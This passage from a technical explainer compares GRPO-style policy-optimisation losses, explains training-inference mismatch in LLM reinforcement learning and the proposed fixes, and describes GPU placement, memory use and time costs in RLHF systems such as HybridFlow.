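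GSPO replaces the token ratios with one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips that ratio. GMPO and CISPO change the same part of the loss in other ways. In the formulas below, "fixed" means that the software treats a number as a constant when it computes the gradient.

```
GRPO:    min( ratio_t · A , clip(ratio_t) · A )

GSPO:    min( s · A , clip(s) · A )
         where s = exp( mean( log ratio_t ) )

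GMPO:    A · exp( mean( log of each clipped ratio_t ) )

CISPO:   fixed( clip(ratio_t) ) · A · log π_t
```

Two hypothetical three-token responses, X and Y, both have positive advantages. In X, every token has become 1% more likely, so all three ratios are 1.01. In Y, the ratios are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.625, which multiply to 1. The table shows the weight each method puts on each token's gradient.

| Method | Limits | Response X | Response Y |
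|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 0, 1, 0.625 |
| GSPO | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| GMPO | 0.67 to 1.49 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 0, 0.98, 0.98 |
| CISPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.01, 1.01, 1.01 | 1.2, 1, 0.8 |

GRPO keeps all of response X and drops the first token of response Y. GSPO drops all of response X, because its ratio of 1.01 is above the limit, and keeps all of response Y, because its large changes cancel out.

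The GSPO limits in the table are the ones Zheng and colleagues used. They are less strict than they look, because they apply to an average over the response's tokens. A 10,000-token response with an average ratio of 1.0004 has become 55 times as likely. GSPO still clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. They report higher scores for GSPO with the same computation, though they show curves and no table of final scores. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed an extra technique to train properly. This technique, Routing Replay, makes the current actor use the same experts as the old policy.

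"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" gives an explanation that is less convincing than its results. The paper argues that an importance ratio needs many samples to correct for a change of policy, whereas GRPO has only one for each token position. But a ratio from one sample is noisy but correct on average. GSPO's own ratio isn't a proper correction either, because the response that is 55 times as likely would need a weight of 55, and GSPO gives it 1.0004.

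*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports an independent test that is consistent with this objection. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with and without GSPO's importance weights, keeping GSPO's clipping in both runs, and the reward curves mostly overlapped. What seems to matter is which responses the clipping drops, since the weights of the others are almost always close to 1.

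Critics of GSPO have concentrated on its use of one ratio for the whole response. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that one out-of-range ratio discards every token in the response, including those whose probabilities hardly changed, and that large local changes can cancel out, as in response Y. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of the reasoning. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. This last objection is weaker, because GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, and a token's ratio measures how much its probability has changed, not how useful it was.

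GSPO also keeps GRPO's length bias because its gradient still divides by the response's length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a successor that addresses the bias.

### Training: keeping more of the tokens

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GMPO, which uses the geometric mean, as GSPO does, but clips each token's ratio before averaging. Without clipping, the two methods would be identical. In response Y, GMPO stops the first token from contributing to the update but keeps the contributions of the other two. An extreme ratio has little effect on the geometric mean, so GMPO can use wider clipping limits than GRPO.

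CISPO, introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the weight on each token's gradient but never drops the gradient itself, as Lambert explains. The first token of response Y keeps a weight of 1.2, so the optimiser continues to make it more likely, whereas GRPO would stop. CISPO therefore limits how much a token contributes to each update, but not how far repeated updates can change its probability. *MiniMax-M1* reports that, on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO outperformed both GRPO and DAPO and matched DAPO's result in half the steps. Lambert notes that both CISPO and GSPO came from companies training large mixture-of-experts models, where token ratios are especially unstable.

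A 2026 alternative removes the importance ratio's abrupt cut-off. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, replace the clipped term with a squared distance from a target:

```
loss_t = max( 0 , α − sign(A) · log ratio_t )²
```

With α = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the upward push on a token's probability weakens steadily as its ratio rises from 1 and reaches zero at 1.22. The loss uses only the sign of the advantage, so a slightly good response gets the same push as an excellent one.

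Rane and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Anthropic's conversations with three random seeds. In PPO, the new loss raised the average reward-model score from 0.195 to 0.500. In GRPO, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457, but the standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.080 to 0.027. The new loss didn't consistently reduce how far the actor moved from the old policy. The GRPO runs used only two responses per prompt, so unless the two scores tied, the normalised advantages were equal in size and ignoring their size lost no information. Larger groups would be a harder test because their advantages can differ in size.

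### Comparisons with the rest held fixed

Most of these papers compare a new method with plain GRPO, often after changing several things at once. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more useful because they followed Dr. GRPO's training set-up. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.5% | 42.1% | 43.9% |
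| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.2% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.3% | 61.5% | 63.4% |

Dr. GRPO barely changed accuracy on the first two models, which fits Liu and colleagues' claim that it saves tokens while preserving performance. It gained 2.2 points on the third model, which already wrote long chains of thought. GMPO's gains on the first two models are small. Each model gave one greedy answer per question, so one more correct AIME answer raises the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points.

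Zhao and colleagues also varied the parts of GMPO separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2% |
| GMPO, clipping each token | 52.7% |
| GMPO, clipping the whole response | 52.6% |
| GMPO without clipping | 52.3% |
| GMPO without dividing by length | 52.0% |

Most of the gain remains without any clipping, and switching between clipping tokens and clipping whole responses changes the score by 0.1 points. Removing the length from GMPO's formula also turns the geometric mean into a product, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of Dr. GRPO's correction. All these runs used a dense 7-billion-parameter model and eight updates per batch, so they don't show whether clipping whole responses matters more for the mixture-of-experts models that GSPO was designed for.

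## Why is the log-probability of each token computed twice?

The generator returns a log-probability for every token, but many pipelines compute these values again with a second forward pass in the preparation stage. Sheng and colleagues say that this second pass is optional in PPO and that both results are the same if generation and training use the same numerical precision.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that generation and training programs can give a token widely different probabilities even when the weights are identical. They compared vLLM, a program for fast generation, with FSDP, PyTorch's system for training large models. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. The model is therefore trained on responses that were, in effect, generated by a slightly different model, a problem known as training-inference mismatch.

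### Why the two results differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training language models, has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, with rounding after each step, gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078.

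The generator and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. The generator's kernels are tuned for producing one token at a time, while the trainer's are tuned for processing whole responses. The order can also depend on how many requests the generator is handling, so the same text can get different probabilities at different times.

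The two log-probabilities usually differ very little. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them token by token in a sentence written by Qwen3-8B. They nearly agreed at most positions, but at one position the generator's most likely token was "that" and the trainer's was a colon followed by a line break. In a training run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small in every batch, but the largest differences were close to 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in probability.

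Rounding has larger effects in mixture-of-experts models. A router in each layer scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for last place, the generator may use one and the trainer the other. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of 2 were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

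*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these numerical differences from mistakes in how the programs exchange data. One mistake is to report a token's probability from before top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If the excluded tokens had a combined probability of 0.1, a token with an original probability of 0.45 had a 0.5 chance of selection, so the generator should report 0.5. Another mistake is to send the trainer the response as text, because splitting the text into tokens again can produce different tokens. Sending the token IDs avoids this.

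### Three policies and two ratios

An update involves three versions of the actor. The behaviour policy, μ, is the model as the generator ran it. The old policy, π_old, and the current actor, π, are the two in PPO's importance ratio, and both run in the trainer. verl, the open-source library that implements HybridFlow, uses the same three policies. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio between the current actor and the behaviour policy into two factors:

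```
π_t / μ_t  =  (π_t / π_old,t)  ·  (π_old,t / μ_t)
```

The first factor is PPO's importance ratio. The second measures the mismatch, and also the effect of older weights if the generator used them. Ordinary PPO clips the first factor and treats the second as 1.

Suppose the first token of response 1 has these log-probabilities:

| Policy | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | −0.9 | 0.41 |
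| Old policy | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| Current actor | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The first factor is exp(0.1) = 1.105 and the second is exp(0.4) = 1.492, so the full ratio is 1.649. PPO uses only the first factor, which is within its limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the token's advantage of 1.831 to get 2.02. The full ratio would give 3.02, which is larger because the generator samples this token less often than the old policy would, so each occurrence should count for more.

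A pipeline can skip the second pass and divide by the generator's probability instead, which developers call bypass. For this token, the ratio would then be 1.49 before the first update, and clipping would remove the token's gradient even though the actor hadn't changed. A pipeline needs both log-probabilities to clip only changes in the actor's probabilities and also correct the mismatch. If it makes just one update per batch, that update's forward pass already provides the old log-probabilities, so it doesn't need a separate pass.

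### Runs that collapsed

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem while using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools over several turns. They describe four runs, with either one or four updates per batch. All four learned steadily at first, but then their gradients exploded and the models collapsed. The standard fixes didn't help. They suspected the software rather than the algorithm because even the runs with one update per batch failed, but these runs alone weren't enough to prove it.

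*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides a more direct test. It introduces VeXact, a generator whose log-probabilities match FSDP's exactly, and compares it with vLLM. The first comparison uses REINFORCE to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems, with one update per batch.

| Generator | Training reward | AIME 2024 reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
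| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The decline with vLLM began after step 280. The second comparison used GRPO with Qwen3-1.7B and four minibatches per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed log-probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero. Runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model led to the same conclusion.

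In the run with recomputed log-probabilities, the usual KL measurements stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. This happened because they used the ratio of the current actor to the old policy, which leaves out the mismatch.

Bypass failed even though it divides by the correct probability. One likely reason is that the trainer calculates gradients from its own version of the model, and an update that makes a token more likely in the trainer may not do so in the generator. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of the tokens' log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantages, compared with none under VeXact. The zero is surprising because updates for different tokens change the same weights and should sometimes conflict.

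A large mismatch on a few tokens can cause training to collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes responses in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the generator and as little as 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens' probabilities differed by about 0.001. Training can also collapse for other reasons. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific code, describes a run in which the reward collapsed while the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities rose from 0.938 to 0.955.

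### Correcting the loss

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's PPO loss by the missing factor, up to a cap C. Masking drops the token if the factor is above the cap:

```
ρ_t = π_old,t / μ_t

TIS:      loss_t = min(ρ_t, C) · PPO loss_t
Masking:  loss_t = ρ_t · PPO loss_t   if ρ_t ≤ C, otherwise 0
```

Both methods stop a few very large ratios from dominating the update. Some masks also have a lower limit. The table shows the weights three tokens would get with a cap of 3 and, in the last column, a lower limit of one third.

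| Generator's probability | Trainer's probability | ρ | TIS | Masking | Two-sided masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |

IcePop masks individual tokens with large discrepancies. Such token-level corrections all nearly or completely remove the bad token but keep the text after it, which the trainer's version of the model would rarely have reached. The last row, which resembles the tokens in *LongCat-Next*, shows this limitation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ρ_t corrects only the choice of the next token, not the probability of the preceding text. This may be why TIS delayed the collapse in *LongCat-Next* by only a few steps, while strict filtering of the training data prevented it.

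An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response. Zheng, Lin and colleagues show that token-level weights approximate this product when every ratio is close to 1:

```
(1 + δ_1) · (1 + δ_2) · ... ≈ 1 + δ_1 + δ_2 + ...
```

For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With δ = 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2, so the approximation is poor even though each token differs by only 0.1%.

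Liu, Li and colleagues therefore use the ratio for the whole response and mask responses whose ratio exceeds the cap. This is more accurate but much noisier. With a cap of 3, a 1,000-token response is masked if the trainer gives each token a probability just 0.11% higher than the generator did. They also developed a mask based on the geometric mean of the token ratios, which doesn't grow with length, and report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it. Swift, another training library, has an option that masks a response only if its discrepancy is large and its advantage is negative.

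*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) tested several corrections on 1,460 mathematics questions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100% on them. Where the table gives two figures, the first is from verl and the second is from Oat, another training framework.

| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Result |
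|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82%, 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with whole-response masking | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

TIS helped, but not enough. The results fit the two failures that Li and Liu (2025) describe, in which bias pushes the actor towards the wrong solution and variance stalls its progress. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that combining TIS with whole-response masking worked better and closely followed the VeXact run. The masking worked better with the ratio of the old policy to the behaviour policy than with the ratio of the current actor to the behaviour policy.

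*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* lists score centering alongside TIS. Score centering subtracts the average gradient of the log-probability. The proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient assumes that this average is zero. With a mismatch it isn't, so the actor drifts even if every response gets the same reward.

### Removing the mismatch

Qi and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to BF16. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for range and 7 for precision, whereas FP16, an older format, uses 5 and 10. The next FP16 number after 1 is 1.00098, so the earlier sum with 0.003 gives the same result in either order. BF16 became standard because its wide range suits pretraining. FP16 needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before the backward pass so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divides the gradients by the same number.

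Using FP16 for both generation and training made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. It also prevented collapses in other settings. For example, OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. The algorithms in the 1,460-question test performed almost identically in FP16, so some of the published differences between GRPO's successors may reflect how well each method tolerates the mismatch.

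Precision probably has to be high and also match between the trainer and the generator. In *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl*, Qwen3-0.6B failed to learn the trivial task of ending its response immediately when the script used TRL's default 32-bit precision (FP32). However, Qi and colleagues got stable training with a BF16 trainer and an FP32 generator, though generation took nearly three times as long.

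For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues propose Rollout Routing Replay. The generator records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still calculates the experts' weights from its own router scores s, so the router continues to learn:

```
weight of expert i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

(i and j cover only the experts the generator chose)
```

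Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and made large discrepancies ten times rarer. In one experiment, GRPO without replay collapsed at step 120. Ma and colleagues report that replay prevented collapse and outperformed both GSPO and TIS. Zheng, Lin and colleagues caution that replay changes what the trainer optimises, because the current actor might have chosen other experts. The earlier form of Routing Replay, which reuses the old policy's experts, avoids this change in the first minibatch but doesn't address the mismatch between the programs.

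The most thorough remedy is to make both programs do exactly the same arithmetic. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but the trainer must use matching kernels too. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every kernel in the forward pass of vLLM and TorchTitan, a training framework. With Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, the KL divergence between the two programs was exactly zero, and the model reached a higher reward in fewer steps.

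### Which approach to use

Qi and colleagues argue that a correction in the loss optimises the wrong model, because it makes the update right for the actor as it runs in the trainer, while users receive the actor as it runs in the generation software. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the generator's policy as the one to optimise. As evidence, Qi and colleagues report that whole-response masking in BF16 reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39% for FP16. Masking discards data, so slower learning could also explain part of that gap.

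The VeXact experiments suggest that a good correction can nearly remove the mismatch, but the developer needs an exact run to know whether the thresholds are right. Both the GRPO comparison with VeXact and the FP16 test used small models and the same set of questions, so they are weak evidence about which approach works best at a larger scale.

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| TIS or masking | A second forward pass, plus bias, noise or lost data |
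| FP16 | Loss scaling, and a risk of overflow in very large models |
| Rollout Routing Replay | 3.45% slower, with extra memory for the recorded choices |
| Exact kernels in vLLM and TorchTitan | 2.4 times slower |

Qi and colleagues estimate that the second pass takes about 25% of training time, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. On that assumption, the second pass makes training a third longer and accounts for a quarter of the new total. Neither figure includes generation.

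One advantage of corrections in the loss over exact kernels is that they let the generator run at lower precision to save time. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later paper on TIS, reports that TIS stabilised training even when the generator used much coarser numbers (aggressive quantisation).

Developers can also combine the approaches. Zheng, Lin and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours for experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with an importance-sampling correction was the most stable method. With several updates, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay for stability.

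Researchers also disagree about whether the mismatch changes during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* treats the numerical part as roughly constant, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Precision*, found that it grew together with the noise in the gradient. They propose changing the learning-rate schedule rather than the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues' results may explain the disagreement, since the mismatch stayed bounded in their stable runs and grew before each collapse. The weights change during a run even though the kernels stay the same, and some weights may make rounding errors matter more.

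## How are the models placed on GPUs, and where does the time go?

Generation and training run in separate programs because they load a GPU in opposite ways. Before a GPU can calculate with a model's weights, it has to read them from its memory, and either the reading or the arithmetic can take longer. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB in BF16. NVIDIA's A100, a common GPU in RLHF experiments from 2024, can read about 2,000 GB and do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, which gives these minimum times:

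| Work | Reading the weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One new token for 1 response | 7 ms | 0.04 ms |
| One new token for each of 156 responses | 7 ms | 7 ms |
| Forward pass over a complete 1,024-token response | 7 ms | 46 ms |

Memory bandwidth therefore limits generation, while arithmetic limits training. The generator also reads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so in practice generation depends even more on bandwidth. Large batches help because each read of the weights serves every response in the batch.

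In *PEARL*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) observed the difference while training an agent on software tasks. Over one interval, writing new tokens accounted for 3% of the tokens but 74% of the time. Processing prompts and tool outputs accounted for the rest, so a written token took about 80 times as long as a processed one on average.

### Dividing a model among GPUs

Large models need several GPUs. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among a group of GPUs, which exchange results at each layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of layers. Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, each on a different part of the batch.

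Training does a lot of arithmetic per layer, so it can use many GPUs for one copy of the model. During generation, splitting a layer across eight GPUs leaves each one with very little work per token. A developer with eight GPUs might therefore train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model across all of them but generate with four copies, each on two GPUs.

Sheng and colleagues measured the effect on 16 GPUs, using 8-way tensor parallelism for training. Generation with 2-way tensor parallelism took 60.3% less time than with 8-way for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4-way took 36.4% less time than 8-way for a 13-billion-parameter model. Smaller groups gave no further speedup because each GPU had to hold a larger KV cache.

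### How much memory the models need

Suppose training uses BF16 weights, FP32 gradients and the Adam optimiser. The optimiser also keeps an FP32 master copy of the weights, because BF16 has too little precision to record very small updates.

| Contents | Bytes per parameter, trained | Bytes per parameter, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 2 |
| FP32 gradients | 4 | 0 |
| FP32 master copy | 4 | 0 |
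| Adam's two running statistics | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 2 |

A model with 7 billion parameters then needs 126 GB if it is trainable and 14 GB if it is frozen.

| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 126 GB | 126 GB |
| Critic | 126 GB | None |
| Reference policy | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 280 GB | 154 GB |

These totals leave out the KV cache and the activations (the intermediate results that the backward pass needs), both of which can be large. Removing the critic saves 45%, close to the 46% that Li and colleagues calculated for ReMax, assuming more memory per trained model. On the assumptions used for the totals here, Safe-RLHF's six models need 420 GB. GRPO with a program as the scorer and no KL penalty needs only the actor's 126 GB.

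PPO's models take up 280 GB in total, or 35 GB per GPU when spread evenly over eight 80 GB GPUs. During generation, the actor uses only its 14 GB of weights, and the other 266 GB sit idle. Some systems therefore keep idle models in the computer's main memory and load them onto the GPUs shortly before using them.

### Shared or separate GPUs

PPO's four models can share GPUs in 15 ways. The table compares the arrangements of three systems older than HybridFlow. DeepSpeed-Chat put all the models on the same GPUs, NeMo-Aligner split them between two sets of GPUs, and OpenRLHF put each model on its own GPUs.

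| Placement | Preparation | Training | GPUs left idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on the same GPUs | One forward pass at a time | Actor and critic in turn | None |
| Actor and reference policy on one set, critic and reward model on another | Reference pass in parallel with the other two | Actor and critic in parallel | The second set during generation |
| Each model on its own GPUs | All three passes in parallel | Actor and critic in parallel | All but the actor's during generation, and the frozen models' during training |

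However the models are placed on GPUs, generation can't run in parallel with the other work on the same batch unless the software passes on each response as it finishes.

For example, suppose that when each computation uses the whole cluster, generation takes 10 seconds, each of the three forward passes takes 1, and training the actor and the critic takes 4 each. With all the models on the same GPUs, an iteration takes 10 + 3 + 8 = 21 seconds. With the models split between two equal sets of GPUs, it would take 10 + 2 + 4 = 16 seconds if every computation were as fast on half the GPUs, and 32 seconds if each took twice as long. Splitting is faster only if each computation takes less than about 1.31 times as long on half the GPUs. This happens in clusters that are large for the batch, where each GPU has too few responses to use its full capacity.

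Sheng and colleagues found this pattern with a fixed batch of 1,024 prompts:

| Models | GPUs | Fastest placement |
|---|---|---|
| Four of equal size | 16 to 64 | All together |
| Four of 13 billion parameters | 96 | Two sets |
| Four of 13 billion parameters | 128 | Separate: 64 for the actor, 32 for the critic, 16 for each frozen model |
| Four of 34 billion parameters | 96 and 128 | Two sets |
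| 13-billion actor and reference policy, 70-billion critic and reward model | Up to 64 | All together |
| The same | 96 | Two sets |
| The same | 128 | Critic on 64, the other three on 64 |

Much of the gain from putting the models on separate GPUs comes from training the actor and critic in parallel. GRPO has no critic, so there is less reason to separate its models.

### Moving the actor's weights

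If the actor uses different layouts for training and generation, the software has to rearrange its weights in every iteration. Suppose 16 GPUs train two copies of the actor with 8-way tensor parallelism, then generate with 2-way tensor parallelism. Each GPU holds an eighth of the model during training but needs half for generation, so it has to fetch another three eighths.

HybridFlow's formula gives the same result. M is the model size, t, p and d are the tensor, pipeline and data parallel sizes in training, and the subscript g marks the same sizes in generation. There is no pipeline parallelism here, so p and p_g are 1.

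```
HybridFlow:      M · (t·p − t_g·p_g) / (t_g·p_g·t·p)
                 = M · (8 − 2) / (2 · 8)  =  0.375 M

DeepSpeed-Chat:  M · (t·p·d − 1) / (t·p·d)
                 = M · 15 / 16            =  0.94 M
```

DeepSpeed-Chat divides the training weights among all 16 GPUs, then collects the whole model on each GPU before discarding the weights that GPU doesn't need. For a 7-billion-parameter model, each GPU receives about 13.1 GB and holds 14 GB of weights at the peak, compared with 5.25 GB and 7 GB in HybridFlow.

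HybridFlow does this by choosing which GPUs generate together. In the table, half A is the first four eighths of the model and half B is the last four.

| GPU | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth held in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Half needed if neighbours form pairs | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Half needed in HybridFlow | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

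HybridFlow pairs GPU 1 with GPU 5, GPU 2 with GPU 6, and so on, so every GPU can reuse the weights it already holds when it switches from training to generation. If neighbouring GPUs were paired instead, GPUs 2, 4, 5 and 7 would each hold an eighth of the weights that is not in the half they need for generation, and would have to store it separately for the next training stage. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, HybridFlow's method cut the switching time by 55.2% on average, or 11.7 seconds.

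When the trainer and generator have separate GPUs, the weights have to cross the network. According to *fabric-lib* (2025), this can take existing software tens to hundreds of seconds for a model with a trillion parameters. Many programs collect all the weights on one training GPU and broadcast them from there, which makes that GPU's network connection the bottleneck. *fabric-lib* instead describes sending each piece directly from a training GPU that has it to a generation GPU that needs it, which took 1.3 seconds with 256 training and 128 generation GPUs.

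Updating the weights can take much longer than sending them over the network. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that updating about 260 GB of weights takes 15 to 18 seconds, although sending them to one machine takes only about 0.7 seconds. Most of the time is spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that the two programs may store the same weights in different shapes, orders and number formats, or merge several arrays into one.

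How much these seconds matter depends on the length of an iteration. *NCCL M2N* (2026) describes a test that trained DeepSeek-V3 on sequences of only 1,536 tokens, where the transfer took 5.78 seconds, 29% of an iteration. Cutting it to 2.77 seconds made each iteration 12.7% shorter. The same saving would hardly be noticeable in reasoning runs whose iterations take many minutes.

### One controller or many

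In a single-controller system, one central program tells all the GPUs what to do and when. The whole algorithm can be a short script, but sending every small operation from one program to a large cluster is slow. In a multi-controller system, each GPU runs its own program and exchanges data directly with the others. This is faster, but changing one model's code can mean changing the code of every model that depends on it.

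HybridFlow combines the two approaches. A single controller calls whole functions on a model, such as `compute_values`, and the GPUs assigned to that model run the function under their own controllers. The single controller makes only a few such calls per iteration, so it adds little delay.

Accounts differ on whether the data also passes through the central program. Sheng and colleagues write that this program handles only references to the data, while the GPUs exchange the data itself. *DISTFLOW* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes verl, the open-source version of HybridFlow, as loading the dataset on one node and collecting all intermediate results there. If both descriptions are accurate, verl 0.4.0, the version tested in *DISTFLOW*, had departed from the published design.

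DistFlow removes the central node. Each GPU's worker loads its own share of the prompts, and a buffer on each machine exchanges intermediate results with the other machines when the next stage divides the batch differently. Wang and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.09 to 1.64 times over verl for PPO and up to 2.62 times for GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the speed-up grew from 1.48 times with 8,000-token contexts to 2.03 times with 64,000-token contexts.

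DistFlow's headline speedup of 7 times over verl comes from tests on vision-language models, with batches kept small so that verl would not run out of memory. For a 72-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, the batch was 16 prompts, which few developers would use on such a cluster. A 700-step GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs is a better guide. DistFlow finished it in 21% less time, with matching reward curves.

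### HybridFlow's speed-ups

Sheng and colleagues tested HybridFlow on up to 128 A100 GPUs, with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives its speed-ups for PPO.

| Compared with | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 times | 7.84 times |
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 times | 5.93 times |
| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 times | 20.57 times |

The last row is weak evidence about placement or resharding, because NeMo-Aligner's generator had no KV cache and generation took up to 81.2% of its iteration time. All three are early versions from 2024, so the figures don't show how HybridFlow compares with current software.

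In their survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing such speed-ups across papers. HybridFlow's own reported speed-ups range from 1.53 to 20.57 times, depending on the configuration and baseline. Another system, StreamRL, was up to 2.12 times as fast as verl but at most 1.41 times as fast as a baseline built by StreamRL's developers. Of the 80 methods the survey compares, only 12 are reported both to run faster and to need less generation for learning.

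HybridFlow's tests also fixed every response at 1,024 tokens. Sheng and colleagues did this for fairness, because the older systems might not have been able to replace finished responses with new ones during generation. Responses of equal length finish together, so the results leave out the time that GPUs normally spend waiting for the longest one.

### Where the time goes in reasoning and agent training

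In one of HybridFlow's tests, generation and actor training together took 58.9% of the time. In more recent reasoning and agent training, generation alone often takes more than that. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed GRPO with a 14-billion-parameter model on three tasks:

| Task | Generation | Scoring | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
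| Answers scored by a language model | 71% | 7% | 22% |

*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports larger shares for 32-billion-parameter models. *Seer* (2025) covers three production workloads, and *TAILROLL* (2026) gives times for long reasoning. The next table compares these results with those of Zhu and colleagues and of Gholipour and colleagues.

| Source | Workload | Generation's share |
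|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| He and colleagues | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| He and colleagues | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| *Seer* | Production workloads | 63% to 87% |
| *TAILROLL* | Reasoning, up to 16,000 tokens | 62% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Software agent | 82% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production prompts | 49% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production prompts with long reasoning | 58% |

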